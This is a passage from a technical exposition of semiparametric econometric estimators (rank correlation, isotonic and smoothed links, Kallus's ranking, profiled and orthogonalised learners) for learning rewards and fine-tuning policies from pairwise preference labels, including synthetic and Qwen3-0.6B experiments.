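Reward 1 gives both wins a larger difference than both losses, so its AUC is 1. Reward 2 orders three of the four win-loss combinations correctly but wrongly ranks pair 3 above pair 2. Its ROC curve rises to one half, runs right to one half, rises to 1 and runs right to the end, so the area under it is $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot 1=0.75$. Both rewards match three of the four labels, so they tie under maximum score.

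Sorting avoids the $n^2$ comparisons. If we rank the pairs from the smallest predicted difference to the largest, the number of correct combinations is the sum of the ranks of the $n_1$ wins minus $n_1(n_1+1)/2$. Under reward 2, the wins have ranks 2 and 4, so the number is $6-3=3$. Abrevaya and Hausman (1999), in *Semiparametric Estimation with Mismeasured Dependent Variables*, use a rank sum of this kind because it is quicker to compute. With only two possible labels, the rank sum has the same maximiser as Han's criterion.

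Adding a constant to every predicted difference does not change how the differences rank. If annotators give the first position a fixed bonus on every pair, rank correlation therefore works without a randomised display order, provided the dataset keeps the responses in the order annotators saw them. However, rank correlation cannot estimate the value of a feature that differs by the same amount in every pair. In the politeness example, if the polite response always came first, politeness would add the same amount $b$ to every difference, and every value of $b$ would give the same AUC.

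### Why the true reward comes out on top

Take two pairs in which the first response wins with probabilities $p_i$ and $p_j$. Pair $i$ is a win and pair $j$ a loss with probability $p_i(1-p_j)$, and the reverse happens with probability $p_j(1-p_i)$. The first minus the second is

$$p_i(1-p_j)-p_j(1-p_i)=p_i-p_j,$$

so the reward scores more on average if it gives the larger difference to the pair with the higher win rate. Under the common-link assumption, that is also the pair with the larger true reward difference. The true reward therefore makes the best call on every two pairs at once, and no other reward has a higher expected AUC.

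In the earlier three-response example, the true rewards (2, 1.9 and 0) and the fitted scores (2, 0.1 and 0) predict the same winners. If the noise is logistic and every ordered pair is equally common, the true rewards have an expected AUC of 83.8% and the fitted scores have an expected AUC of 76.1%.

Kallus proves the converse, that a reward reaches the maximum only if some increasing function maps its differences to the true ones. If the pairs are varied enough, the additivity argument then determines the reward up to scale. The criterion also compares pairs from different prompts, so all prompts share the same scale, as policy training requires.

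### Why it converges faster

When the weights change slightly, the maximum score objective changes only for pairs whose predicted reward difference crosses zero, and each of those changes it by a full match. Rank correlation compares each pair's difference with those of all the other pairs rather than with zero. If the first response won, the pair contributes the share of losing pairs (those whose first response lost) that rank below it, and a small change in the weights moves that share only a little. Each comparison is still a step function of the weights, but the average over many thresholds is smooth. The rate is therefore $n^{-1/2}$, for the same reason as with the log-likelihood.

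*The Limiting Distribution of the Maximum Rank Correlation Estimator* (Sherman, 1993) proves that the estimates have a normal limiting distribution. The proof splits the criterion into three parts: its expected value, an average with one smooth term per observation, and a remainder from interactions between observations, which is negligible near the true parameter values. The paper also gives a consistent estimator of the estimates' covariance matrix, so ordinary confidence intervals are available.

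Under this theory, 95% of estimates in the politeness example fall within about 0.14 of the true value with a random display order and 1,000 labels, compared with 0.40 for maximum score. With 100,000 labels, the ranges are 0.014 and 0.09, respectively.

The intervals are much less trustworthy with many features. *On Rank Estimators in Increasing Dimensions* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2019) shows that with $p$ parameters the error can still shrink like $\sqrt{p/n}$, the best rate one can hope for. But the normal approximation often needs $n$ to be far larger than $p^2$, and in the paper's simulations it worsened quickly as $p$ grew. For a linear reward on 1,000 features of a frozen language model, reliable intervals may require far more than a million labels.

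### Kallus's ranking learner

Kallus applies the criterion to policies by maximising the AUC of the index $t_\theta$, the difference between two responses' log-probability ratios. The guarantee for this learner combines three bounds:

- An index with nearly the best AUC must be close to the true index, up to scale. The AUC shortfall is at least proportional to the squared error. In the politeness example, overestimating $b$ by $d$ lowers the AUC by about $0.095\,d^2$.
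- With enough labels, the policy with the highest AUC in the sample has nearly the highest AUC in the population.
- A small error in the index means a small error in the policy's probabilities, once the developer has rescaled it to the divergence budget.

For simple policy classes, the policy error shrinks like $\sqrt{\log n/n}$, but for flexible ones the guarantee can be very weak, as in an example from Kallus where the rate is about $n^{-1/12}$. At that rate, halving the bound takes about 4,000 times as many labels. The theorem also requires that the class contains the best policy, that the link's slope stays away from zero, and that the reward differences fill an interval.

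### Pairs-of-pairs DPO

Gradient methods can't optimise a criterion made of steps, so Kallus replaces them with the logistic loss. The practical version also assumes a symmetric link. Swapping the two responses then turns a win with difference $t$ into a loss with difference $-t$, and every label can serve as either. Let $s_i$ be the index of pair $i$ with the chosen response placed first. If pair $i$ serves as the win and pair $j$ as the loss, the comparison is correct when $s_i>-s_j$, or $s_i+s_j>0$. The loss is therefore

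$$\sum_{i,j}\log\big(1+e^{-(s_i+s_j)}\big),$$

which Kallus calls pairs-of-pairs DPO. Ordinary DPO, with its scale absorbed into the index, sums $\log(1+e^{-s_i})$ over single pairs.

In training, each batch of $B$ labels supplies all $B^2$ combinations. A batch of 64 gives 4,096 terms with little extra compute, because the network still evaluates only 128 responses. The terms reuse the same 64 labels, so they contain less information than 4,096 separate labels would.

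Kallus notes that the theorem doesn't cover this version, and the gap is a serious one. Suppose exactly one of two pairs was a win. The log-odds that it was pair $i$ are

$$\log\frac{p_i(1-p_j)}{p_j(1-p_i)}=\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}-\log\frac{p_j}{1-p_j}.$$

The logistic loss is smallest when the fitted differences reproduce these log-odds, which happens when each pair's difference equals the logit of its win rate. The Bradley-Terry fit has the same target, so a wrong link can cause the same mistakes. In the four-item example, pairs-of-pairs DPO would also rank B above A, while the exact AUC would not determine their order.

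Kallus cites results that bound the AUC shortfall by the excess logistic loss. The excess is measured against the best score any function could give each pair, and if the link isn't logistic, a reward model can't bring it to zero, even with unlimited labels. In Kallus's synthetic experiment, pairs-of-pairs DPO did get worse as the link moved away from the logistic. Using the sigmoid $\sigma(-\lambda(s_i+s_j))$ and raising $\lambda$ during training, as for maximum score, should bring the loss closer to the AUC, but Kallus tests only the logistic version.

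### Randomly flipped labels

Some labels are wrong for reasons that have nothing to do with the responses, such as a slip of the mouse. Hausman, Abrevaya and Scott-Morton (1998), in *Misclassification of the dependent variable in a discrete-response setting*, study binary choices with constant flip rates. Let $a_0$ be the chance that a label records a win for the first response when the annotator preferred the second, and $a_1$ the chance of the opposite error. The observed win rate is

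$$G(\Delta)=a_0+(1-a_0-a_1)\,F(\Delta).$$

If the flip rates satisfy $a_0+a_1<1$, then $G$ is increasing. The common-link assumption then holds with $G$ in place of $F$, and rank correlation recovers the same reward even when the flip rates are unknown. If the sum exceeds 1, as when someone swaps the chosen and rejected columns, rank correlation recovers the reverse order.

Maximum score is more fragile here. With $F(0)=\tfrac12$, the formula gives $G(0)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12(a_0-a_1)$, so the median assumption survives only if $a_0=a_1$.

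Flip rates in real data can be very unequal. *Mismeasured Variables in Econometric Analysis* (Hausman, 2001) reports that Hausman and his co-authors estimated these rates in survey data on job changes. About 6% of people who had kept their jobs appeared as job changers, while 31% of those who had changed jobs appeared not to have. Suppose preference labels had $a_0=0.06$ and $a_1=0.31$, with logistic noise. A first response as good as the second would win 37.5% of the time, and its reward would have to be 0.84 higher for it to win half the time. In the politeness example, if the polite response came first in 80% of pairs, maximum score would converge to a value of about 1.5 for politeness, while rank correlation would converge to the true value, 2.

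This requires keeping the pairs in display order and comparing wins with losses without swapping responses, because $G$ isn't symmetric. Pairs-of-pairs DPO swaps them. Randomising the display order removes the problem for both methods, since each response is then subject to the average flip rate of 18.5%.

Even then, the flips make each label less informative because they flatten the link by 37%, in line with a result that *Misclassification in Binary Choice Models* attributes to Hausman and his co-authors. A logit or probit fit that ignores the flips is also inconsistent. Hausman reports simulations in which flipping as few as 2% of labels caused significant bias, even in large samples.

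Abrevaya and Hausman show that flip rates can vary with how strongly the annotator prefers one response, as long as a stronger preference for the first response never makes a recorded win for that response less likely. This allows for annotators who make more mistakes on close pairs.

### When the noise differs between pairs

Rank correlation fails if a pair with a smaller reward difference can have a higher win rate. In the earlier example, annotators prefer A to both B and C 51% of the time, and B to C 99% of the time. Judging by the win rates, B and C should have the largest reward difference, but in the true order, A, B, C, the difference between A and C must be larger. The true order therefore reaches an expected AUC of at most 67.0%, while B, A, C reaches 77.4%, so rank correlation favors the same wrong order as the Bradley-Terry fit.

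Noise that varies only from prompt to prompt does less damage. If annotators are twice as noisy on essay prompts as on others, a flexible reward model can halve its essay rewards so that the same link function fits every prompt. The order within each prompt stays correct, but a policy trained on those rewards will change too little on essays.

Repeated labels can reveal the harmful kind. Under a common link, if A is better than B and B is better than C, annotators must choose A over C at least as often as they choose B over C. Here they choose A over C 51% of the time instead of 99%, and 20 labels per pair would be enough to detect this.

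With one label per pair, a developer can sort held-out pairs into groups, for example by how much the responses differ in length, and compare win rates at the same fitted difference. With 2,000 pairs per group and win rates near 73%, a gap of four percentage points is almost three standard errors. Abrevaya and Hausman propose a formal test for linear models. It fits the weights within each group and checks whether their average differs from the weights fitted to the whole sample.

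Abrevaya and Hausman's remedy is also the averaged within-group estimate, which requires a common link only inside each group. In a neural version, each batch would combine only pairs from the same group. Smaller groups make the assumption weaker but leave fewer comparisons. With one pair per group and a symmetric link, only the terms with $i=j$ remain, and the condition $s_i+s_i>0$ gives the maximum score objective. Abrevaya and Hausman warn that precision drops sharply when the errors can depend on many features, so it makes sense to group only by the features most likely to affect the noise.

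## Fitting the reward and the noise distribution together

Rank correlation recovers the reward without estimating the link function, but two other estimators from econometrics fit both. They find the best link for each candidate reward, then choose the reward that, with its fitted link, makes the labels most probable. Both still need the common-link assumption, but they also give choice probabilities. Cosslett fits the link as an increasing step function, while Klein and Spady (1993), in *An Efficient Semiparametric Estimator for Binary Response Models*, fit it as a smooth curve. Kallus adapts both to policies, using the index $t_\theta$ as the predicted reward difference.

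### Why a free link can't rescue a wrong reward

A link function gives the same probability to every pair with the same predicted reward difference. Suppose the first response wins 90% of the time in one pair and 60% in another, and a wrong reward predicts a difference of 1 for both. The best link then gives both pairs 75%, and the average log-likelihood per label falls from −0.499 to −0.562. Under the common-link assumption, pairs with the same true reward difference have the same win rate, so no other reward has a higher expected likelihood than the true one.

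The step-function version has the same limits as rank correlation. It also ranks B first in the example with win rates of 51%, 51% and 99%, and it doesn't determine the order of A and B in the four-item example.

### Pooling six labels

For a fixed reward, the pool adjacent violators algorithm finds the best increasing link. It sorts the pairs by predicted difference and starts with a win probability of 1 for each win and 0 for each loss. Wherever a probability is higher than the next one, it merges the two groups of pairs and gives the merged group its average win rate.

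| Predicted difference | −1.5 | −0.6 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First response | lost | won | lost | lost | won | won |
| Start | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| First merge | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Second merge | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |

After the second merge the probabilities never fall, so the algorithm stops. Groeneboom and Hendrickx (2016), in *Current status linear regression*, describe the same solution geometrically, as the slopes of a string pulled tight underneath the points on a plot of the running total of wins (0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3) against the number of pairs so far. The slopes here are 0, 1/3 and 1.

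Averaging the labels in a merged group gives the win probability that makes those labels most likely. For example, one win in three labels is most probable when the win probability is 1/3. The average also minimises squared error, so least squares gives the same link, as *Nonparametric Least Squares Estimators for Interval Censoring* (2025) notes for an equivalent problem in medical statistics.

With this link, the six labels have a probability of $\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac23$, or 14.8%. If a second reward swaps the order of the pairs at −0.6 and −0.2, only one win and one loss need merging, and the probability rises to 25%. Any two rewards that put the six pairs in the same order give the labels the same probability, however large the predicted differences are. The objective is therefore flat between jumps, like the maximum score objective.

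A network flexible enough to rank every loss below every win would fit 100% of the training labels, with a link function that jumps from 0 to 1. It would only have memorised those labels, so choosing when to stop training requires held-out labels.

### Alternating between link and reward

Kallus's version, the profiled learner, computes the predicted differences, fits the link by pooling, takes several gradient steps on the policy with that link held fixed, and repeats. In statistics, "profiling" means maximising over one unknown separately for each value of another. The learner only approximates this, because it doesn't refit the link after every gradient step.

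Flat steps are a problem for the gradient updates. For a link $\Psi$, the log-likelihood of a label $y$ changes with the predicted difference $t$ at the rate

$$\big(y-\Psi(t)\big)\,\frac{\Psi'(t)}{\Psi(t)\,(1-\Psi(t))}.$$

With the logistic link the fraction equals 1, so every wrong prediction moves the reward. With a step function the slope $\Psi'$ is zero except at the jumps, so most labels have no effect. There are also few jumps. In simulations with about 150 to 8,100 observations, Gu and Koenker found that the number of jumps grew much more slowly than the sample size (*Nonparametric maximum likelihood methods for binary response models with random coefficients*, 2018). Kallus therefore interpolates between the steps.

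Yamasaki's isotonic Bradley-Terry model uses the same alternation for sports, with a separate score for each player. It starts from the logistic link and joins the pooled values with straight lines. A line search picks each step size so that the training error never rises. After the first round, however, the score update is no longer a convex problem and can stop at a local optimum.

Yamasaki also forces the link to be symmetric by entering every result a second time with the players swapped. On the six labels above, this gives a probability of 1/2 for all differences between −0.6 and 0.6, so three of the six pairs become predicted ties. Because of such ties, he ranks players by the sum of their predicted win probabilities instead of by their scores.

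Too many rounds made the predictions worse, and Yamasaki chooses the number by cross-validation. In most of his synthetic settings, the best version refitted the link once and kept the Bradley-Terry scores. Refitting the link alone can improve the probabilities and create ties, but it can't reverse the order of two players. If a fitted link improves held-out likelihood, a developer should therefore check whether the gain came before or after the reward changed.

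### What is known about its accuracy

Cosslett proved that the weights and the link are both consistent. Kallus proves that the profiled learner's policy, once rescaled to the divergence budget, converges to the best policy. Besides the conditions for identification, the proof assumes that:

- the policy class contains the best policy and is not too complex, even after rescaling its indices to a common size;
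- the log-probability ratios are bounded, and the data cover the responses that the reference model can produce;
- no single value of the predicted difference has positive probability, and win rates are not the same for all pairs.

The theorem gives no convergence rate, so it says nothing about how many labels are enough.

The convergence rate is uncertain even for linear rewards. Groeneboom and Hendrickx cite a proof that the error in the weights shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/3}$, and leave open whether it reaches $n^{-1/2}$. The fitted link has an error of order $n^{-1/3}$, which seems to disturb the likelihood by order $n^{-2/3}$. An error $d$ in the weights lowers the likelihood by about $d^2$, so this argument can't rule out errors smaller than $n^{-1/3}$. *Least squares estimation in the monotone single index model* (2016) obtains the same rate for a least squares version and suggests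 that the rate may be an artifact of the proof. The question was still open for that version when Balabdaoui and Groeneboom (2020) returned to it in *Profile least squares estimators in the monotone single index model*.

A small change avoids the problem. Keep the pooled link $\hat F_b$ for each set of weights $b$, but instead of maximising the likelihood, solve

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(y_i-\hat F_b(b\cdot x_i)\big)\,x_i=0.$$

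This is the condition that defines the Bradley-Terry fit, with the pooled link in place of the logistic curve. Groeneboom and Hendrickx prove that equations of this type give estimates with an error of order $n^{-1/2}$ and a normal limiting distribution, if one leaves out pairs whose fitted probability is close to 0 or 1. In their simulations, these estimates also varied clearly less than maximum likelihood estimates. *Score estimation in the monotone single index model* (Balabdaoui, Groeneboom and Hendrickx, 2017) extends the $n^{-1/2}$ rate beyond binary labels.

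The equation doesn't contain the slope of the link, so flat steps don't cause problems. For a neural reward model, the corresponding update would multiply each prediction error by the gradient of the predicted difference and leave out the fraction in the formula above. The theory covers only linear rewards, but this update looks like a better starting point than interpolating a step function.

### A smooth link instead of steps

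Another way to remove the jumps is to smooth the likelihood. Cosslett (2005), in *Efficient Estimation of Semiparametric Models by Smoothed Maximum Likelihood*, does this for his own estimator. Klein and Spady estimate the win rate at each predicted difference by averaging the labels of pairs with similar differences. A common form of this average, and the one Kallus uses, is

$$\hat g(u)=\frac{\sum_j K\big((u-t_j)/h\big)\,y_j}{\sum_j K\big((u-t_j)/h\big)},$$

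where $K$ is a bell-shaped weight and the bandwidth $h$ sets how far the average reaches. The estimated probabilities go into the usual log-likelihood, and the algorithm looks for the reward that maximises it, recomputing $\hat g$ as the reward changes.

The average for each pair must leave out that pair's own label. In the six-label example, the first response lost the pair at 0.3. With a normal curve for $K$ and a bandwidth of 0.5, the other five labels give it a win probability of 54%. Including the pair's own label lowers this to 31%, which looks like a better prediction only because the average already contains the answer. If own labels were included and the bandwidth were very narrow, every reward would appear to fit perfectly, because each pair's average would be almost equal to its own label.

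The method doesn't require $\hat g$ to be increasing. Reversing the sign of every predicted difference mirrors the fitted curve and leaves the likelihood unchanged, so the method can't distinguish the reward from its negative. Without a correction, it could train a policy to produce the worst responses. After training, Kallus computes the covariance between the predicted difference and the label, and reverses the sign if the covariance is negative. This takes few labels. If reward differences are normal with standard deviation 1 and the noise is logistic, then with 100 labels the covariance for the true reward is about 4.5 standard errors above zero.

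For linear rewards, Klein and Spady prove that their estimator is consistent, asymptotically normal and as precise as any estimator can be in large samples when the link is unknown. It is delicate in practice, and several works describe patches for it. *Estimates of derivatives of (log) densities and related objects* (2020), for example, mentions trimming and a small added constant, which keep the estimated probabilities between 0 and 1. In *A Simplified Klein–Spady Estimator for Binary Choice Models*, Hjertstrand, Proctor and Westerlund (2025) report that others have found the original very difficult to implement and poor in small samples, and they propose a simpler version.

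### Why errors in the link mostly cancel

The estimated link is never exactly right, but small errors in it have little effect on the reward. One reason is that the true win rate minimises the expected log loss, and the loss is nearly flat around its minimum. If the true rate is 70%, an estimate of 72% adds 0.0010 to the expected loss and an estimate of 74% adds 0.0040, about four times as much for twice the error.

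What matters for choosing a reward is whether these errors favour one candidate over another. Take a linear reward near the truth. A small change in the weights shifts each pair's predicted difference by an amount that depends on its features $x$. Refitting the link absorbs the average shift among pairs with the same predicted difference $t$, so the labels can push the weights only through what is left, $x-\mathbb E[x\mid t]$. The condition for the best weights is then

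$$\mathbb E\big[\big(y-g(t)\big)\,w(t)\,\big(x-\mathbb E[x\mid t]\big)\big]=0,$$

where $w(t)$ is the same fraction as in the gradient formula. Suppose the estimated link is too high by $e(t)$. This adds $-e(t)\,w(t)\,(x-\mathbb E[x\mid t])$ inside the expectation. Among pairs with the same $t$, the last factor averages to zero, so the whole term does too. The remaining effects involve products of errors, which is what "second order" means. Statisticians call this property orthogonality, and Kallus names the method the orthogonalised learner after it.

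The Bradley-Terry condition uses $x$ in place of $x-\mathbb E[x\mid t]$. At the true weights, the gap between the true link and the logistic curve is also a function of $t$, but its product with $x$ need not average to zero.

### The guarantee for policies

Kallus's theorem bounds the error in the learned policy's index, after the sign correction and up to scale. With probability at least $1-\delta$ and enough labels, it is at most

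$$c\,\big[(1+\Gamma)\,S_n+\zeta\,(\Gamma+\zeta)\big].$$

$\zeta$ is the largest typical error in the estimated link across candidate policies, and $\Gamma$ measures how quickly that error changes as the policy moves away from the best one. They appear only as products, apart from the factor $1+\Gamma$. $S_n$ is the error from having only $n$ labels, and it grows as $\delta$ gets smaller. It is about $\sqrt{\log n/n}$ for simple policy classes and shrinks more slowly for flexible ones. In the example from Kallus where the ranking learner's error shrinks like $n^{-1/12}$, this learner's shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$, up to logarithmic factors, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many labels.

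As with the ranking learner, a small index error then means a small policy error: the average difference between the learned and the best policy's probabilities is at most a constant times the index error. Choosing the penalty weight on $m$ held-out prompts adds a further error of order $m^{-1/2}$, up to logarithmic factors. Together the results require that:

- the policy class contains the best policy within the divergence budget, and always choosing the highest-reward response would exceed that budget;
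- log-probability ratios are bounded, and the labelled pairs cover whatever the reference model can produce, as they do when both responses come from that model;
- the reference model gives each response it can produce at least some fixed minimum probability;
- all pairs share one link, whose slope never gets close to zero, and win rates vary smoothly with every candidate's predicted difference;
- if some curve can nearly convert a candidate's predicted differences into the true ones, a straight line can do so nearly as well;
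- the estimated probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, and separate labels supply the link and the sign.

The first condition is the least plausible for a small fine-tuned model, and nobody can check it from the labels. The theorem also doesn't specify the constant $c$, which grows in the proof as the link gets flatter. The theorem gives a reason to expect more labels to help, but it can't be used to calculate how many are needed.

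Link errors become negligible only if the link is estimated well enough. Kallus shows that fitting a short straight line around each point, instead of taking a simple average, makes $\zeta\,(\Gamma+\zeta)$ shrink like $m^{-3/5}$ with $m$ labels when the win-rate curves are sufficiently smooth. This is faster than $n^{-1/2}$ if $m$ is close to $n$. The proof gives only $m^{-1/3}$ for the simple average, but the experiments still use it.

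### Settings for neural policies

Kallus trained the orthogonalised learner with these settings:

| Choice | Small network | Language model | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels used for the link | all 1,000 | buffer of up to 4,096 recent labels | estimating a curve from one small batch |
| Bandwidth, in standard deviations of $t$ | 0.25 | 0.5 | a curve that chases single labels (too narrow) or is almost flat (too wide) |
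| Limits on probabilities | $10^{-6}$ and $1-10^{-6}$ | $10^{-4}$ and $1-10^{-4}$ | infinite loss when a "certain" prediction is wrong |
| Share of logistic link mixed in | none | 5% | no gradient where the curve is flat |

The bandwidth needs to be measured in standard deviations because the scale of $t$ is arbitrary. With a fixed bandwidth, a network could sharpen its link just by scaling up its predictions. The limits on probabilities cap the loss from a single label at 13.8 in the small network and 9.2 in the language model.

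The buffer stores each predicted difference from when the pair came up in training, so older entries describe an earlier policy. Kallus also treats the stored values as constants when computing gradients, so the link does not become a second model to train. But this shortcut removes the $\mathbb E[x\mid t]$ term, which comes from how the link changes with the weights. A bandwidth that is too wide can then bias the reward directly, so the practical version is probably more sensitive to the bandwidth than the theorem implies. A useful check is to train with two or three bandwidths and compare how the resulting rewards order held-out pairs.

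For the profiled learner on the language model, Kallus smoothed the steps by averaging over nearby ones, mixed in the same 5% of the logistic link, kept probabilities between $10^{-6}$ and $1-10^{-6}$, and refitted the link every 50 gradient steps. On the small network, straight lines between the steps were enough, and both learners began with a short run of DPO.

Kallus also suggests a simpler method, which fits a first policy, estimates the link once from that policy's predicted differences, and then trains again with the estimated link in place of the logistic curve. The second stage is as easy to run as DPO. The method has no proof yet, and a poor first policy would give a poor estimate of the link.

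### The synthetic experiment

The first experiment compares all three of Kallus's learners with DPO on a problem where the true reward is known. Each prompt is a list of 20 random numbers, and the reference policy chooses each of ten possible responses equally often. A randomly generated network with two hidden layers defines the best policy and hence the reward. The trained policies have the same architecture, so the policy class contains the best policy.

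Each run used 1,000 labelled pairs, and Kallus repeated it 1,000 times for each of seven links. The links are averages of two logistic curves, shifted left and right by $s$:

$$\tfrac12\,\sigma\big(4(\Delta-s)\big)+\tfrac12\,\sigma\big(4(\Delta+s)\big),\qquad s=0,\ 0.25,\ \dots,\ 1.5.$$

The link is logistic at $s=0$ and close to a staircase at $s=1.5$, where a response that is better by 1 wins 56% of the time and one that is better by 2 wins 94% of the time. No logistic curve comes close to matching both rates.

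Kallus compared the policies' average true reward at a divergence of 0.2 from the reference policy. All the methods did well when the link was logistic. DPO got worse as $s$ grew. Pairs-of-pairs DPO, which stands in for the ranking learner, maintained its reward at small shifts but declined at larger ones, as one would expect from its logistic loss. The profiled learner's reward was lower than the orthogonalised learner's but changed little with $s$. Kallus attributes the lower reward to the profiled learner's rough objective, and its slight decline at large shifts to the weak signal from close pairs.

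The orthogonalised learner did best at every value of $s$, and with 1,000 replications, chance is not a plausible explanation for this. But the setting suits the learner unusually well: it has one shared link, simulated labels, a network that can represent the best policy, and few enough pairs to keep in memory.

### The language-model experiment

In the second experiment, Kallus fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a 0.6-billion-parameter language model, on 5,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. Kallus first trained the model briefly on 2,000 good answers to obtain the reference model, which then wrote two responses to each prompt. An existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B, scored the responses. Kallus divided the score differences by their standard deviation and drew simulated labels from the shifted links, this time without the factor of 4. Neither experiment used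 human labels.

Each method trained a small set of added weights for 100 batches of four pairs. The same reward model then scored new responses to 64 of the 5,000 prompts, at a divergence of 0.5. Kallus ran four replications and advises reading the results only qualitatively.

The methods performed similarly under the logistic link. DPO got worse as the shift grew, and the other three were more robust. Pairs-of-pairs DPO was the most stable of the three. Kallus attributes the greater noise in the profiled and orthogonalised learners to their more complicated training. The short runs probably added to it, since a hundred batches of four contain only 400 labels, so the orthogonalised learner's buffer was never a tenth full.

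It is also unclear how much the shape of the link mattered here. Without the factor of 4, a shift of 1.5 gives a curve within about one percentage point of a flatter logistic curve, $\sigma(0.65\,\Delta)$, for reward differences up to 2. DPO can absorb the factor of 0.65 into the scale of its rewards. The logistic assumption would fit poorly only for larger shifts or pairs with unusually large reward differences.

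Pairs-of-pairs DPO has the same target as DPO with unlimited data, so its advantage isn't good evidence of robustness to an unknown link. The method may have made better use of small batches. One could separate the two explanations by training DPO and the orthogonalised learner on all 5,000 labels, with the steep links from the synthetic experiment, and checking whether the gap between them grows with the shift.

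## How many more labels the weaker assumptions cost

When the noise is logistic, the Bradley-Terry fit needs the fewest labels. Dropping the logistic curve but keeping a common link increases the number of labels needed by a roughly fixed, often small percentage. Using the median assumption alone multiplies the number needed by a factor that grows with the required precision.

### From rates to label budgets

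With 10,000 labels, $n^{-1/2}$ is 0.010, the smoothed maximum score rate $n^{-2/5}$ is 0.025, and the maximum score rate $n^{-1/3}$ is 0.046. Halving the error at these rates takes 4, 5.7 and 8 times as many labels, respectively. If each error were equal to its rate, smoothed maximum score would need 100,000 labels to reach an error of 0.010, and maximum score would need a million.

Real errors also depend on constants. In the politeness example, where politeness is worth 2 points of accuracy and the noise is logistic, 95% of Bradley-Terry estimates fall within $4.5\,n^{-1/2}$ of the true value. For maximum score the range is $4.0\,n^{-1/3}$. The two methods therefore need these numbers of labels for the same precision:

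| 95% of estimates within | Bradley-Terry fit | Maximum score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 1,000 | 22,000 |
| 0.045 | 10,000 | 700,000 |
| 0.014 | 100,000 | 22 million |

The difference matters less if the reward model only has to order responses. With 10,000 labels, the range for maximum score is 0.19. An error of that size misorders fewer than 5% of pairs, all with reward differences below 0.19.

### The cost of an unknown link

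Suppose the noise is logistic and the true reward difference in a pair is $t=s(x_1+b\,x_2)$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are feature differences, $b$ is the unknown weight and $s$ sets the scale. A small error $\delta$ in $b$ shifts each predicted difference by $s\,\delta\,x_2$, which lowers the expected log-likelihood by about $\tfrac12\sigma'(t)\,(s\,\delta\,x_2)^2$. The slope $\sigma'(t)$ is largest for close pairs, so their win rates change most for a given shift.

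In a Bradley-Terry fit, a change of scale can absorb the part of this shift that is a multiple of $t$. An unknown link can absorb any smooth function $g(t)$, as in the previous section. Only the rest of the shift provides evidence about $b$, so the information per label is

$$I_{\text{known}}=s^2\min_a\,\mathbb E\big[\sigma'(t)(x_2-a\,t)^2\big],\qquad I_{\text{unknown}}=s^2\min_g\,\mathbb E\big[\sigma'(t)(x_2-g(t))^2\big].$$

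The best $g(t)$ is the average of $x_2$ among pairs with reward difference $t$. In large samples, the best estimator has variance $1/(nI)$, so $I_{\text{unknown}}/I_{\text{known}}$ is the highest efficiency possible when the link is unknown.

Suppose that, with weights $\sigma'(t)$, the best multiple of $t$ explains 20% of the variation in $x_2$ and the best function of $t$ explains 28%. The efficiency is then $0.72/0.80=0.90$, so the best estimator with an unknown link needs 11% more labels than a Bradley-Terry fit, or about 11,100 instead of 10,000.

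If the features are normally distributed, the average of $x_2$ at each $t$ is a multiple of $t$. The best curve is then a straight line, and not knowing the link requires no extra labels in large samples. The politeness example requires no extra labels either, as long as the display order is random, because the reward difference then doesn't help predict whether the polite response came first.

At the other extreme, if the polite response always comes first, then $g(t)=1$ and all the information about $b$ is lost. A Bradley-Terry fit can still estimate $b$, but only because it assumes a symmetric link.

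Cosslett (1987), in *Efficiency Bounds for Distribution-Free Estimators*, derived the general bound, which also covers noise that isn't logistic. He found that not knowing the noise distribution usually reduces precision, though not when the features are normally distributed. He also proved that if the noise is known only to have median zero, no regular estimator exists for a constant term, such as a bonus for the first position. A regular estimator is one whose large-sample behaviour doesn't change abruptly with tiny changes in the truth. If the noise is also symmetric, the constant has a finite bound.

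### Which estimators reach the bound

The Klein and Spady estimator reaches Cosslett's bound, but rank correlation generally doesn't, even though it converges at the same rate. In large samples, it behaves like the solution of

$$\mathbb E\big[(y-F(t))\,d(t)\,(x_2-\mathbb E[x_2\mid t])\big]=0,$$

where $d(t)$ is the density of reward differences. The most precise equation has $F'(t)/[F(t)(1-F(t))]$ in place of $d(t)$. For logistic noise this fraction is 1, so all pairs should get the same weight. Rank correlation instead gives more weight to pairs with common reward differences, because each pair then has many others close enough for a small change in the weights to reverse their order.

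In the politeness example, the differences are evenly spread and rank correlation reaches the bound. When the features are normally distributed and the reward differences have a standard deviation of 1, rank correlation has an efficiency of 91%, so it needs about 10% more labels than a method that reaches the bound.

The bound applies to large samples and assumes the software finds the best fit. Hjertstrand and colleagues applied the Klein-Spady estimator to data on saving among 661 children and adolescents, and found that its coefficients could be several times larger when the software started from one point than from another. A developer who sees such instability can't rely on an estimated loss of 11%.

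### Why the median assumption costs more

Under the median assumption, the noise on one pair gives no information about the noise on another. If the noise is logistic, changing $b$ from 2 to 2.1 in the earlier politeness example affects win rates across the whole range of pairs, and it takes about 2,100 labels to separate the two values by two standard errors.

If only the median assumption holds, annotators with $b=2.1$ could choose exactly as annotators with $b=2.0$ do on almost every pair. The exceptions are pairs where the polite response is between 2.0 and 2.1 points less accurate. On these pairs, the polite response must win slightly more than half the time if $b=2.1$, instead of slightly less. These pairs make up 2.5% of the data, and their win rates change by at most about 2.5 percentage points. Separating the two values of $b$ by two standard errors takes about 190,000 labels with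 any estimator.

In general, a change of $\delta$ in the weights can alter win rates by as little as order $\delta$, and only on a share of pairs of order $\delta$. The evidence from a label is proportional to the square of the change in its pair's win rate, so the average evidence per label is of order $\delta\cdot\delta^2=\delta^3$. The change is detectable from $n$ labels once $n\delta^3$ is large enough, so the error is of order $n^{-1/3}$. A rate of $n^{-1/2}$ would require average evidence per label of order $\delta^2$.

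*Operational Characteristics of Maximum Score Estimation* (Manski and Thompson, 1985) cites a general proof by the econometrician Gary Chamberlain that no regular estimator converges at the rate $n^{-1/2}$ under Manski's assumptions.

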